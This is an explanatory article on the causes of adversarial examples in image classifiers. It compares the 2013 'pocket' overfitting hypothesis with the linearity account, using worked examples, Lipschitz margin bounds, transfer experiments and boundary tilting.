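# Overfitting and misclassified regions between training points as a cause of adversarial examples

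## Fitting, test error and adversarial error

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier get it wrong, although its true class stays the same. In a typical case, the pixel values of a photograph change too little for a viewer to notice, but the classifier predicts a different animal. Researchers have known since about 2013 that deep neural networks are prone to these errors, including networks that do very well on ordinary test images, and they still disagree about the cause.

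One explanation for adversarial examples is that the classifier overfits, matching its training examples so tightly that small misclassified regions form around and between them. These regions are usually called pockets, a term that goes back to the 2013 work that named adversarial examples. Random test inputs almost never land in a pocket, so the test score stays good, but an attacker who searches for one finds it close by. Whether this explanation is right depends on what "fit", "wrong" and "close" mean.

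### Scores, labels and fit

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image written out as a list of pixel values, and returns a class. In most modern classifiers, a score function gives each class a number, and the predicted class f(x) is the one with the highest score. With two classes, the sign of a single score s(x) is enough to give the class. The decision boundary is the set of points where s(x) = 0 or, with more classes, where the top two scores tie. The score changes gradually with the input but the class jumps at the boundary, so only the score can be smooth in the mathematical sense, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A "smooth classifier" is shorthand for a classifier with a smooth score.

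Training adjusts the score function until its predictions match a set of labelled examples. Training error is the share of those examples that the trained classifier gets wrong. Test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new random input from the same source, which researchers estimate using examples held back from training. In the textbook sense, a classifier overfits when it has learned chance patterns in its training examples, so its training error is low but its test error is noticeably higher.

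Interpolation is the extreme case, in which the classifier fits the training data exactly, including any wrong labels. The oldest example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point. Statisticians long took interpolation as a sign of a bad method, and Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, quote a textbook that rejects a procedure because it interpolates. By then, though, practitioners routinely trained deep networks to zero training error and got good test results, even with many wrong labels in the data. In benign overfitting, a model interpolates noisy data while its test error stays near the best possible value. So a network can overfit in the sense of fitting noise and still have a low test error. The pocket explanation requires only that the network has fitted noise, or more loosely that it fits the training data tightly,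 and not that its test error is high.

Let η(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1. The Bayes classifier, which predicts class 1 whenever η(x) is above one half, has the lowest possible test error. That error is above zero wherever the classes overlap. Belkin and colleagues count a training label as incorrect when it differs from the Bayes classifier's output. A careful viewer can usually tell the class of a photograph, so label noise in photographs mostly consists of annotators' mistakes.

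Image datasets contain many wrong labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set of ImageNet-1k, the standard image benchmark with 1,000 object classes, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show none from any of the 1,000. These labels are used for evaluation, whereas the pocket explanation concerns labels that a model has fitted. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found several mislabelled training images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), two datasets that much of the adversarial literature relies on.

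"Wrong" can therefore mean disagreement with the recorded label, with the true class or with the Bayes classifier. The distinction hardly matters far from the true boundary between classes, except where annotators made mistakes, but near the boundary all three can differ. For example, someone may mean to write a 9 but scrawl a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. If most digits of that shape are 4s, the Bayes classifier would label it a 4, and the annotator may have recorded either.

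The distinction also matters for sets of difficult images. ImageNet-Hard collects images that classifiers tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of them are mislabelled, so a model marked wrong on such an image may well be right. For ImageNet-A, another collection of hard photographs, two judges agreed that 4.0% of a sample of 600 were mislabelled. The true share is probably higher, because the same two judges jointly caught only 40% of the errors on images with independently checked labels.

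### Adversarial error

An attacker works within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. Sanyal and colleagues define the two error rates side by side, for a random input x with label y:

test error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

adversarial error = P[ there is a point z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and f(z) ≠ y ]

Since z may be x itself, adversarial error is never below test error, and at ε = 0 the two are equal. Many papers report robust accuracy instead, which is one minus the adversarial error.

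The bars ‖·‖ stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value. An image has 3,072 such values, and a perturbation that changes them all by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which makes for a weaker attack.

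Test error and adversarial error can differ greatly even in models built to resist attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 models that were adversarially trained, meaning trained on inputs perturbed to maximise the current model's loss. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 perturbation budget has a test error of 6.4% and an adversarial error of at least 24.7%. The second figure is a lower bound because it comes from AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods that can fail to find a misclassified point even when one exists. Across all 98 models in that comparison, the average test error is 12.5% and the average measured adversarial error is 46.6%. The best ordinary classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images has a test error of 0.5%.

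The formula above compares the prediction at z with the label at x, which is only one of the options. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions:

- prediction change: the class predicted at z differs from the class predicted at x;
- corrupted instance: the class predicted at z differs from the true class of x;
- error region: the class predicted at z differs from the true class of z.

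If the classifier is right at x and the true class stays constant within the perturbation budget, the three definitions agree. Otherwise they can differ, even for a perfect classifier. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the true boundary is at 0 and the budget is 0.1. A classifier that is right everywhere has no error region, so its adversarial error is zero under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions it is 10%, because a tenth of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary and can be pushed across it.

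The gap can also run the other way, so that changing a classifier's prediction takes more changes to the input than reaching an input it gets wrong. Diochnos and colleagues studied a case where inputs are random strings of bits, and both the true rule and the learned rule answer "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the learned list has 100 bits and the true list has 10, with no other restriction on how the learned rule can be wrong. By their formulas, an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the prediction, but at most 11 on average to reach an input on which the learned rule errs.

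A pocket is by definition part of the error region, so the explanation concerns the error-region version of adversarial error. Experiments seldom measure this version because nobody has labels for the perturbed points, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains. Researchers instead use the label of the original input and assume that the perturbation budget is too small to change the true class. The corrupted-instance and error-region versions can disagree only for inputs within ε of the true boundary. For images and the usual budgets, these inputs are presumably a small share, though label audits like the ones above are a reason for some caution about where the true boundary lies.

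### How a rare region can be near almost everything

A classifier can be right on nearly all inputs and still have a mistake close to most of them. For example, suppose 10,000 training points are scattered uniformly over a unit square, and 5% of them have the wrong label. Suppose also that the classifier fits all the labels, and that its predictions are wrong within a pocket of radius 0.001 around each of the 500 mislabelled points and correct everywhere else.

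The pockets together cover 500 · π · 0.001², or about 0.16% of the square, which is the test error measured against the true class. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 can move a point into a pocket if the point lies within 0.031 of the pocket's centre. If we ignore the edges of the square, the share of random points that are this close to at least one centre is 1 − exp(−500 · π · 0.031²), or about 78%.

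| Pocket radius | Test error | Budget | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.16% | 0.01 | 17% |
| 0.001 | 0.16% | 0.03 | 78% |
| 0.001 | 0.16% | 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0016% | 0.03 | 76% |

In the last row, shrinking the pockets to a hundredth of their area cuts the test error a hundredfold but barely changes the adversarial error. Once the pockets are much smaller than the budget, the adversarial error depends almost entirely on how many there are and how they are spread. Sanyal and colleagues describe the limiting case, a classifier that agrees with the truth everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. In the square, its test error would be zero, but its adversarial error would still be 76%.

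Random noise would not reveal this vulnerability. A random point shifted by 0.03 in a random direction lands in a pocket about 0.16% of the time, no more often than an unshifted point. An attacker who chooses the direction succeeds almost 500 times as often. Brau and colleagues describe the same contrast in real networks, where adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A noisy test set would not help much either. If fresh labels carry the same 5% noise, the Bayes classifier has a test error of 5.0% and the classifier with the pockets has 5.1%.

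However, the square makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it has only two dimensions. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, only about one random point in a trillion would lie within the same perturbation distance of any of 500 pockets of the same radius, and images have thousands of dimensions. The calculation carries over only if real inputs are far more concentrated than uniform ones, so that much of the data lies close to a mislabelled example. The theorems on fitted label noise, which date from 2018 onwards, either assume this kind of concentration or let the number of training points grow very large. How far image data meet such conditions has to be tested empirically.

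### Margin and smoothness

If tight fitting is the disease, a smoother function looks like the cure. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. For a score s it is the smallest L such that |s(z) − s(x)| ≤ L · ‖z − x‖ for every pair of points. The margin m at x is how far the score lies from the value at which the predicted class changes, which for two classes is |s(x)|. Together they give a guarantee, and the proof takes two lines:

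If ‖z − x‖ < m/L, then |s(z) − s(x)| ≤ L · ‖z − x‖ < m = |s(x)|.

A change smaller than |s(x)| cannot carry the score past zero, so z gets the same class as x.

No attack with a budget below m/L can change the prediction at x. With more than two classes, the margin m is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, as in the systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The guaranteed distance then shrinks by a constant factor, because one perturbation can lower the highest score and raise a rival score at the same time. A theorem by Brau and colleagues gives a distance of m/(√2 · L) for the ℓ2 norm and m/(2L) for ℓ∞.

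L matters only relative to the margin m. Doubling all the scores doubles both m and L but leaves m/L, the decision boundary and every prediction unchanged. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Pay attention to your loss* that any ordinary network has a finite L, so dividing its scores by L gives a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the same accuracy and the same vulnerability to attack. They also proved that essentially any two-class boundary, however intricate, can be produced by a score with constant 1, such as the signed distance to the boundary. Finally, they trained a network with its constant held to 1 until it reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 image classes, with randomly assigned labels, which shows that a small Lipschitz constant alone does not stop a network from memorising noise.

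Smoothness constrains the classifier only once the margins are fixed. In the square example, this means the score must be +1 or −1, according to the label, at every training point. A training point's nearest neighbour is about 0.005 away on average. If a mislabelled point has a correctly labelled neighbour at that distance, the score must change by 2 over a distance of 0.005, so L is at least 400. Closer pairs require a larger L. A pocket of radius 0.001 needs an L of at least 1,000.

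Brau and colleagues stress that the guarantee certifies a prediction as stable, whether or not it is correct. At a mislabelled point fitted with margin 1, the prediction stays wrong to a distance of at least 1/L, so among fits that keep this margin everywhere, a smoother one guarantees wider misclassified regions. Fitting the wrong labels with a much thinner margin could make these regions narrower, but the last row of the table shows how little that may achieve. A smoother fit helps more if it does not fit the wrong labels, or if the misclassified regions came from steep parts of the function that no training label required.

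Does tight fitting create the pockets, or do they also appear in classifiers that fit loosely or learn from clean labels? And does a smoother fit, with smoothness measured relative to its margins, shrink the pockets enough to lower the adversarial error?

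## 2013–2015: the pocket hypothesis and the objection from linearity

The pocket explanation began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). The paper also contains the first evidence against overfitting as the sole cause. About a year later, two of its authors published the main rival account, in which adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions.

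### Searching for the nearest misclassified input

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to test a common assumption, that a network which does well on new photographs also gets the immediate surroundings of each photograph right. They took an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

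Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they repeatedly solved an easier problem. They minimised c times the size of r plus the network's loss for class l, which is small when the network assigns l a high probability. They adjusted c to get the smallest perturbation they could find that still changed the prediction to l. The answer is approximate, so an even closer misclassified image may exist.

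The search succeeded on every image tested, across several MNIST networks, AlexNet (the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition) and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation r divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For AlexNet it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two steps on the 255-step colour scale. For MNIST digits it was about 0.06. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger than the MNIST distortion, still left 51% of the digits correctly classified.

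### Dense like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misclassified inputs form low-probability pockets, which random sampling around an image would rarely find. In their closing discussion they compared these inputs to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a real number drawn at random is almost never rational. Adversarial examples might similarly lie near virtually every test image but be too improbable to turn up in a test set, which would explain how a network vulnerable to them can still do well on test images. They called this a possible explanation and said they did not know how common such inputs were.

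Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described a classifier that fits the analogy exactly. It correctly labels every irrational number as positive or negative and mislabels every rational number. Its test error is zero, yet every input has misclassified neighbours arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin point out that the 2013 paper did not explain why training would produce such a strange classifier, beyond suggesting that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

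The analogy cannot be literally true of a neural network. Because the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, its prediction cannot change within some distance of any correctly classified input. The errors therefore cannot be dense in the mathematical sense, although they can be close to every image. This leaves the weaker claim that the misclassified regions are small, numerous and spread almost everywhere.

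### Weight decay and the distance to an error

If overfitting creates the pockets, models that fit the training data less tightly should have their errors further from the training points. Szegedy and colleagues had some evidence on this from linear classifiers they trained on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay. Weight decay adds λ times the squared weights to the training loss, which discourages large weights and usually reduces overfitting. The last column below gives the average minimum distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero.

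| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 10⁻² | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

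Among the linear classifiers, stronger weight decay more than doubled the distance to an error, but it also nearly tripled the test error. Since rescaling the weights alone does not move the boundary, weight decay must have changed their direction.

The comparison between model types is harder to explain by overfitting. The linear classifier with the least weight decay could not fit its training set, and its training and test errors differed by only 0.7 percentage points. But its adversarial examples were about as close to the original images as those of the two networks that had fitted every training label. So, at least on MNIST, a model can have close adversarial examples without reaching zero training error. The larger network was also slightly less vulnerable than the smaller one, but each was run only once, so the difference may mean nothing.

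### How far each layer can amplify a perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how a tiny change in the input could produce a large change in the output. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and sets negative results to zero. Zeroing negatives never moves two points further apart, so the layer can stretch a perturbation by at most the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. The product of these bounds is an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

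Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a perturbation. The bounds were 2.75 for the first convolutional layer, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the next four, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 790,000, but a perturbation would grow that much only if, at every layer, it pointed in the direction that layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, though small ones would rule them out for a fixed margin. They proposed penalizing each layer's bound during training.

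The calculation uses only the weights and does not measure whether the network has fitted noise. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides from a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, called it unpersuasive because a Lipschitz constant describes the whole function, not its behaviour near a given image. The slides also objected that the networks were not overfitting "in any obvious sense", since they did well on held-out data. They suggested instead that even ten million images leave big gaps around every training point, and that ordinary training does not require the function to be continuous on that small a scale. On this view, the errors come from a lack of constraint between the training points, which does not require the network to have fitted anything wrongly.

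### Transfer to networks trained on other data

Szegedy and colleagues doubted that overfitting alone explained adversarial examples because an example made for one network often fools another, a property called transfer. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with 123 and 456, and trained another 100-100 network on the second half. All three fitted their own half perfectly and had a test error of about 2%.

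The smallest perturbations barely transferred across the split. Those made for the first-half 100-100 network had an average distortion of 0.062 and caused an error rate of 5.9% in the second-half network, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. This is not surprising, since a minimal perturbation only just crosses the boundary of the network it targets. Szegedy and colleagues then scaled the perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1:

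| Perturbations made for | Error of 100-100, first half | Error of 123-456, first half | Error of 100-100, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, first half | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| 123-456, first half | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| 100-100, second half | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| (random noise) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

A network trained on none of the images in the first half of the training set misclassified 43% of the digits perturbed to fool a network trained on that half, sixteen times as many as when noise was added instead. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal" and do not result only from overfitting to one model or one choice of training set.

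The word "only" is important in that conclusion, because sharing the training sample made a large difference. In the first row of the table, a network with a different architecture but the same training images had an error rate of 98%, while one with the same architecture but different images had an error rate of 43%. The experiment is therefore evidence that part of the vulnerability is common to networks trained on the same task and that a good deal of it is tied to the particular sample. People who cite the experiment as evidence against overfitting usually mention only the first finding.

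### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neither extreme nonlinearity nor overfitting is needed. They started from a linear score, s(x) = w · x, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If the attacker may change each of n pixels by up to ε, the most damaging choice is to change every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. When the weights have an average size m (here a weight, not a margin), the score shifts by

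ε · m · n

The shift grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel changes by more than ε. For a 28 × 28 digit (n = 784), with ε = 0.25 and weights that all have size 0.05, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35.

Suppose the score at some digit is 3. The aligned perturbation takes it to −6.8, and an ε of 0.077 would be enough to change the prediction. To change it, a random-sign perturbation would have to shift the score by more than eight times the typical amount, which happens less than once in a quadrillion tries. Yet the misclassified region in this example is half of the input space. So a flat boundary explains why random noise rarely finds adversarial examples just as well as pockets do, although Szegedy and colleagues had taken this rarity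 as a sign of pockets.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Engineers favour components such as rectified linear units because nearly linear functions are easy to train, and they tune older sigmoid networks to stay in their roughly linear range. If that is right, an attacker can treat the loss J as linear around the input and take a single step:

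η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that raises the loss. It needs one gradient calculation, while the 2013 search needed many. For a two-class linear classifier, it finds the exact worst perturbation that changes no pixel by more than that amount.

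At ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, had an error rate of 89.4% on the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

The success of such a crude attack is decent evidence that networks are roughly linear over the distance it covers. But the attack changed every pixel by 0.25, a root-mean-square distortion about four times what the 2013 search had needed on its MNIST networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a change of this size on the ground that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and people read the perturbed digits without trouble. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time have since proved more effective than the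 single step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts this against the linear account, because the extra steps would gain nothing on a truly linear function.

### Does dimension really do the work?

Tanay and Griffin made a simpler objection to the εmn argument. The shift w · η grows with n, but so does the score w · x, and whether the shift changes the classification depends on the ratio between them. In the example above, a shift of 9.8 is enough to reverse a score of 3 but not a score of 30. To test this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear classifier on each. Both classifiers had a test error of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16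 per pixel in both cases, so a fiftyfold increase in dimensions made no visible difference to the perturbation needed per pixel.

They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so its prediction changes only if the right half is turned grey and then the other colour, which also changes the true class. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, contrary to what the 2014 paper claimed.

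More recent experiments favour the dimension argument. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports attacks on image datasets designed to isolate the effect of resolution. As resolution rose from 64 to 400, the average mean squared distortion needed to change the prediction fell about fifteenfold on the VegSeed dataset and five- to sixfold on Food-30. The older test used a linear classifier and two digits stretched by interpolation, so it may have been too easy a case. Higher dimension seems to make trained image classifiers more vulnerable, but the εmn formula by itself doesn't explain why, because it leaves out the size of the score.

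### Adversarial training and the noise controls

The fast gradient sign method takes little compute, so Goodfellow and colleagues could use it throughout training. They gave equal weight to the loss on the original digits and the loss on digits freshly perturbed against the current model. The maxout network's error on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That 2014 figure covers one single-step attack at one perturbation size, so it is only a lower bound on the network's adversarial error.

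As controls, they trained the same kind of network with random noise. The error on adversarial digits was 86.2% when the noise randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel, and 90.4% when each change was drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25. The linear account predicts these high error rates because random changes hardly move the score, so the network learns nothing from them about the aligned direction. But the pocket account also predicts them, since randomly shifted training points would almost never land in a pocket. The controls show that an attack's direction matters, but they do not distinguish between the two accounts.

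Adversarial training also lowered the error on ordinary test digits. With a larger network, which Goodfellow and colleagues described as overfitting slightly, test error fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. Adversarial training therefore acted as a regulariser, which is a little hard to reconcile with the claim that overfitting has nothing to do with the problem. Standard regularisers did less well against adversarial examples. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow's popular article on "myths" about the subject, lists weight decay, noise and averaging over several models among the remedies that had failed. In the 2013 result for linear classifiers, which the failure on deep networks doesn't contradict, weight decay did move the errors farther from the data points, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

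### Contiguous stretches or fine pockets

Goodfellow and colleagues also looked at the shape of the misclassified regions. They moved an image of a 4 along the fast gradient sign direction and plotted the network's score for each class as ε changed. The scores changed nearly linearly with ε, and once the prediction became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. If the misclassified regions were fine pockets, the prediction would have been wrong only briefly before becoming correct again.

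The 2013 data already pointed the same way. When Szegedy and colleagues scaled their perturbations up from about 0.06 to 0.1, each network still misclassified every digit that had been perturbed to fool it. In the earlier example of 500 tiny pockets in a unit square, a point that had moved 0.03 to reach a pocket would move nearly 0.02 further under the same scaling. The pocket is only 0.002 across, so the point would come out the other side. The misclassified regions around MNIST digits are therefore not tiny, scattered round pockets.

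Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this independently by adding random noise to adversarial images. For each of three classifiers, they used 125 adversarial images and made 100 noisy copies of each at every noise level. Only noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had created the adversarial image moved all the copies out of the wrong class. The misclassified regions were therefore not isolated points, but the original images stayed in their correct class under much more noise than the adversarial images stayed in the wrong one.

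In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied a fully connected MNIST network with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 5. They found on average 44 mutually perpendicular directions that each led to an error, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. The count depends heavily on the perturbation budget, not just on the region. By their lemma, if the score is linear and the budget is k times the distance to the boundary, there are about k² such directions (up to the dimension of the input), so a budget between six and seven times that distance is enough for 44.

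Broad regions can still be very numerous. *Multi-attacks*, a 2023 paper on ImageNet classifiers, found single perturbations that change the predictions for over a hundred images at once, each to a different chosen class. From this, it estimates that about 10¹⁰⁰ separate high-confidence regions surround each image. The exponent is unreliable because the estimate rests on what the paper calls a simple toy theory, but it does suggest that "broad regions" and "pockets almost everywhere" are less opposed than they seemed in 2014.

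Goodfellow goes further in his article and claims that most points in space are misclassified. He cites a network that confidently classified about 70% of random noise images as horses. But a noise image has no true class, so the regions containing these images are not pockets in the relevant sense. A region can also fill most of the space yet have almost no probability under the distribution of real images, which is the probability Szegedy and colleagues meant.

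### What transfer rules out

For Goodfellow and colleagues, transfer was the strongest reason to reject overfitting. If overfitting were the cause, they argued, several highly nonlinear models with excess capacity would have no reason to make the same mistakes at the same unfamiliar points. They proposed instead that these networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and that this classifier changes little from one training sample to another. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves that, for linear classifiers trained on independent data, some adversarial directions transfer with high probability, although many others do not.

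Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a deep network by making adversarial examples for a maxout network and giving them to a linear softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is confident only near stored reference points. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

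The argument has been influential. In *Adversarial Examples*, a lecture for a Berkeley course on deep learning, Levine says that if overfitting were the cause, different models would have very different adversarial examples, which is "conclusively not the case". Whether overfitting would produce such differences depends on what the models have in common.

If a second classifier in the unit square example learns from 10,000 fresh points with 500 wrong labels of its own, a point in one of the first classifier's pockets has a 0.16% chance of being in one of the second's, the same as a random point. Szegedy and colleagues measured a transfer rate of 43% between classifiers trained on disjoint halves of MNIST, compared with 2.7% for noise. Independent labelling errors, each with a tight pocket around it, cannot produce that difference. If both classifiers learn from the same 10,000 points, however,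 they fit the same 500 wrong labels and every adversarial example transfers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a short proof that when two networks compute the same function, any attack on the input that works on one works on the other, however different their internals are. This applies equally to two models that have overfitted in the same way and two that have learned the true function.

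This limits what several of the 2014 tests can show. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds and combined their predictions by vote. The ensemble's error was 91.1% on examples made for the whole group and 87.9% on examples made for a single member. The result rules out quirks of each network's random initialisation as the cause, but not faults that all twelve learned from the same training set.

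Only disjoint training data can separate those cases, and the largest early test that used it gave mixed results. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained models on five separate subsets of 10,000 MNIST digits each. With ε = 0.3, at least 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions and at least 49% between deep networks. Transfer was weaker for support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The pocket account would roughly predict this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, because they store their training data, but Papernot and colleagues thought the reason might be that these models have no gradient for an attack to follow.

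Disjoint subsets of one dataset can share labelling errors. If annotators regularly mislabel a certain style of digit, the mistake appears in both subsets and both models learn it. This seems unlikely to explain the MNIST results, since audits have found only a handful of wrong labels there and the adversarial examples are next to every digit. The experiments of 2013 to 2016 don't rule it out for datasets with more consistent labelling errors. Two training sets from the same source also leave the same parts of the input space empty, and similar learning methods may misclassify those parts in the same way.

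Transfer is also less universal than people assumed in 2014. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, though both were vulnerable. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary classifiers have almost no similarity in where they are sensitive, and that a plain attack on one transfers weakly to the others. Adversarially trained classifiers resemble each other much more. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise finds that perturbations made for an ordinary network are highly specific to it, except between closely related models such as two sizes of the same architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer is strongly associated with shared pretraining and, for one of the two attacks, with shared training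 data. These are only associations, but they are what one would expect if models pick up common faults from common data. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that this could happen because a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other, and similar data lead to similar interference.

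The objection from transfer therefore defeats one version of the overfitting account, in which each model has its own small pockets scattered around chance errors in its own sample. It is a weaker objection to the idea that models fit their data badly in ways they share. Linearity does not rule out overfitting either, because a flat boundary can also be overfitted. Tanay and Griffin argued that the strongest adversarial examples of linear classifiers arise from such overfitting, when weak regularisation lets the boundary tilt along directions in which the training data hardly vary.

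## 2016–2023: misclassified regions off the surface where the data lie

Real images take up very little of the space of possible images. If you pick the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image at random, the result looks like static. Researchers therefore commonly assume that real images lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the input space. A misclassified region could be on the manifold, in a gap between training points, where a large enough sample would include an image from that region. It could also be off the manifold, where ordinary data would never reveal it. Overfitting in the textbook sense shows up as errors on the manifold, since test images come from there. Between 2016 and 2023, several groups argued that most adversarial examples are off the manifold.

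### A boundary that tilts along a flat direction

Tanay and Griffin found that the comparison with rational numbers lacked a mechanism, and they proposed boundary tilting as one. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how it works.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, u and v. The coordinate u is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, around −1 in class A and around +1 in class B. The coordinate v has mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.01 in both classes, so it carries no information about the class. The best boundary is the line u = 0.

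Two training points are on the wrong side of this line: a B at (−0.2, 0.02) and an A at (0.2, −0.02). By chance, v is positive for the B and negative for the A. The tilted boundary u + 20v = 0 classifies both correctly, giving the B a score of −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 and the A a score of −0.2. The distance from a point to this boundary is |u + 20v| / √(1 + 20²), which is about 0.05 for the centre of class B at (1, 0).

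| Boundary | Test error | Distance from class centre | Adversarial error, ℓ2 budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 2.3% | 1 | 3.6% |
| u + 20v = 0 | 3.2% | 0.05 | 97% |

Test error rises by less than a percentage point, while the boundary comes twenty times closer to the data. If v varied one tenth as much, a boundary with ten times the tilt would have the same test error and be another ten times closer. The misclassified region in this example consists of the two wedges between the lines, which cover nearly half the plane rather than a small pocket. Few points fall in it because the data stay so close to the u axis.

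Tanay and Griffin derived a formula for how many predictions change when a boundary tilts through normally distributed data. If the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the predictions, but points on the high-variance axis end up about six times closer to the boundary.

### When regularisation undoes the tilt

Tanay and Griffin judged whether a linear classifier was tilted too far by comparing it with the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary lies halfway between the average images of the two classes. Tilting away from that boundary can improve accuracy up to a point. Beyond that point, some less tilted classifier does at least as well on the data, so the extra tilt only improves the fit to particular training points, which they call overfitting.

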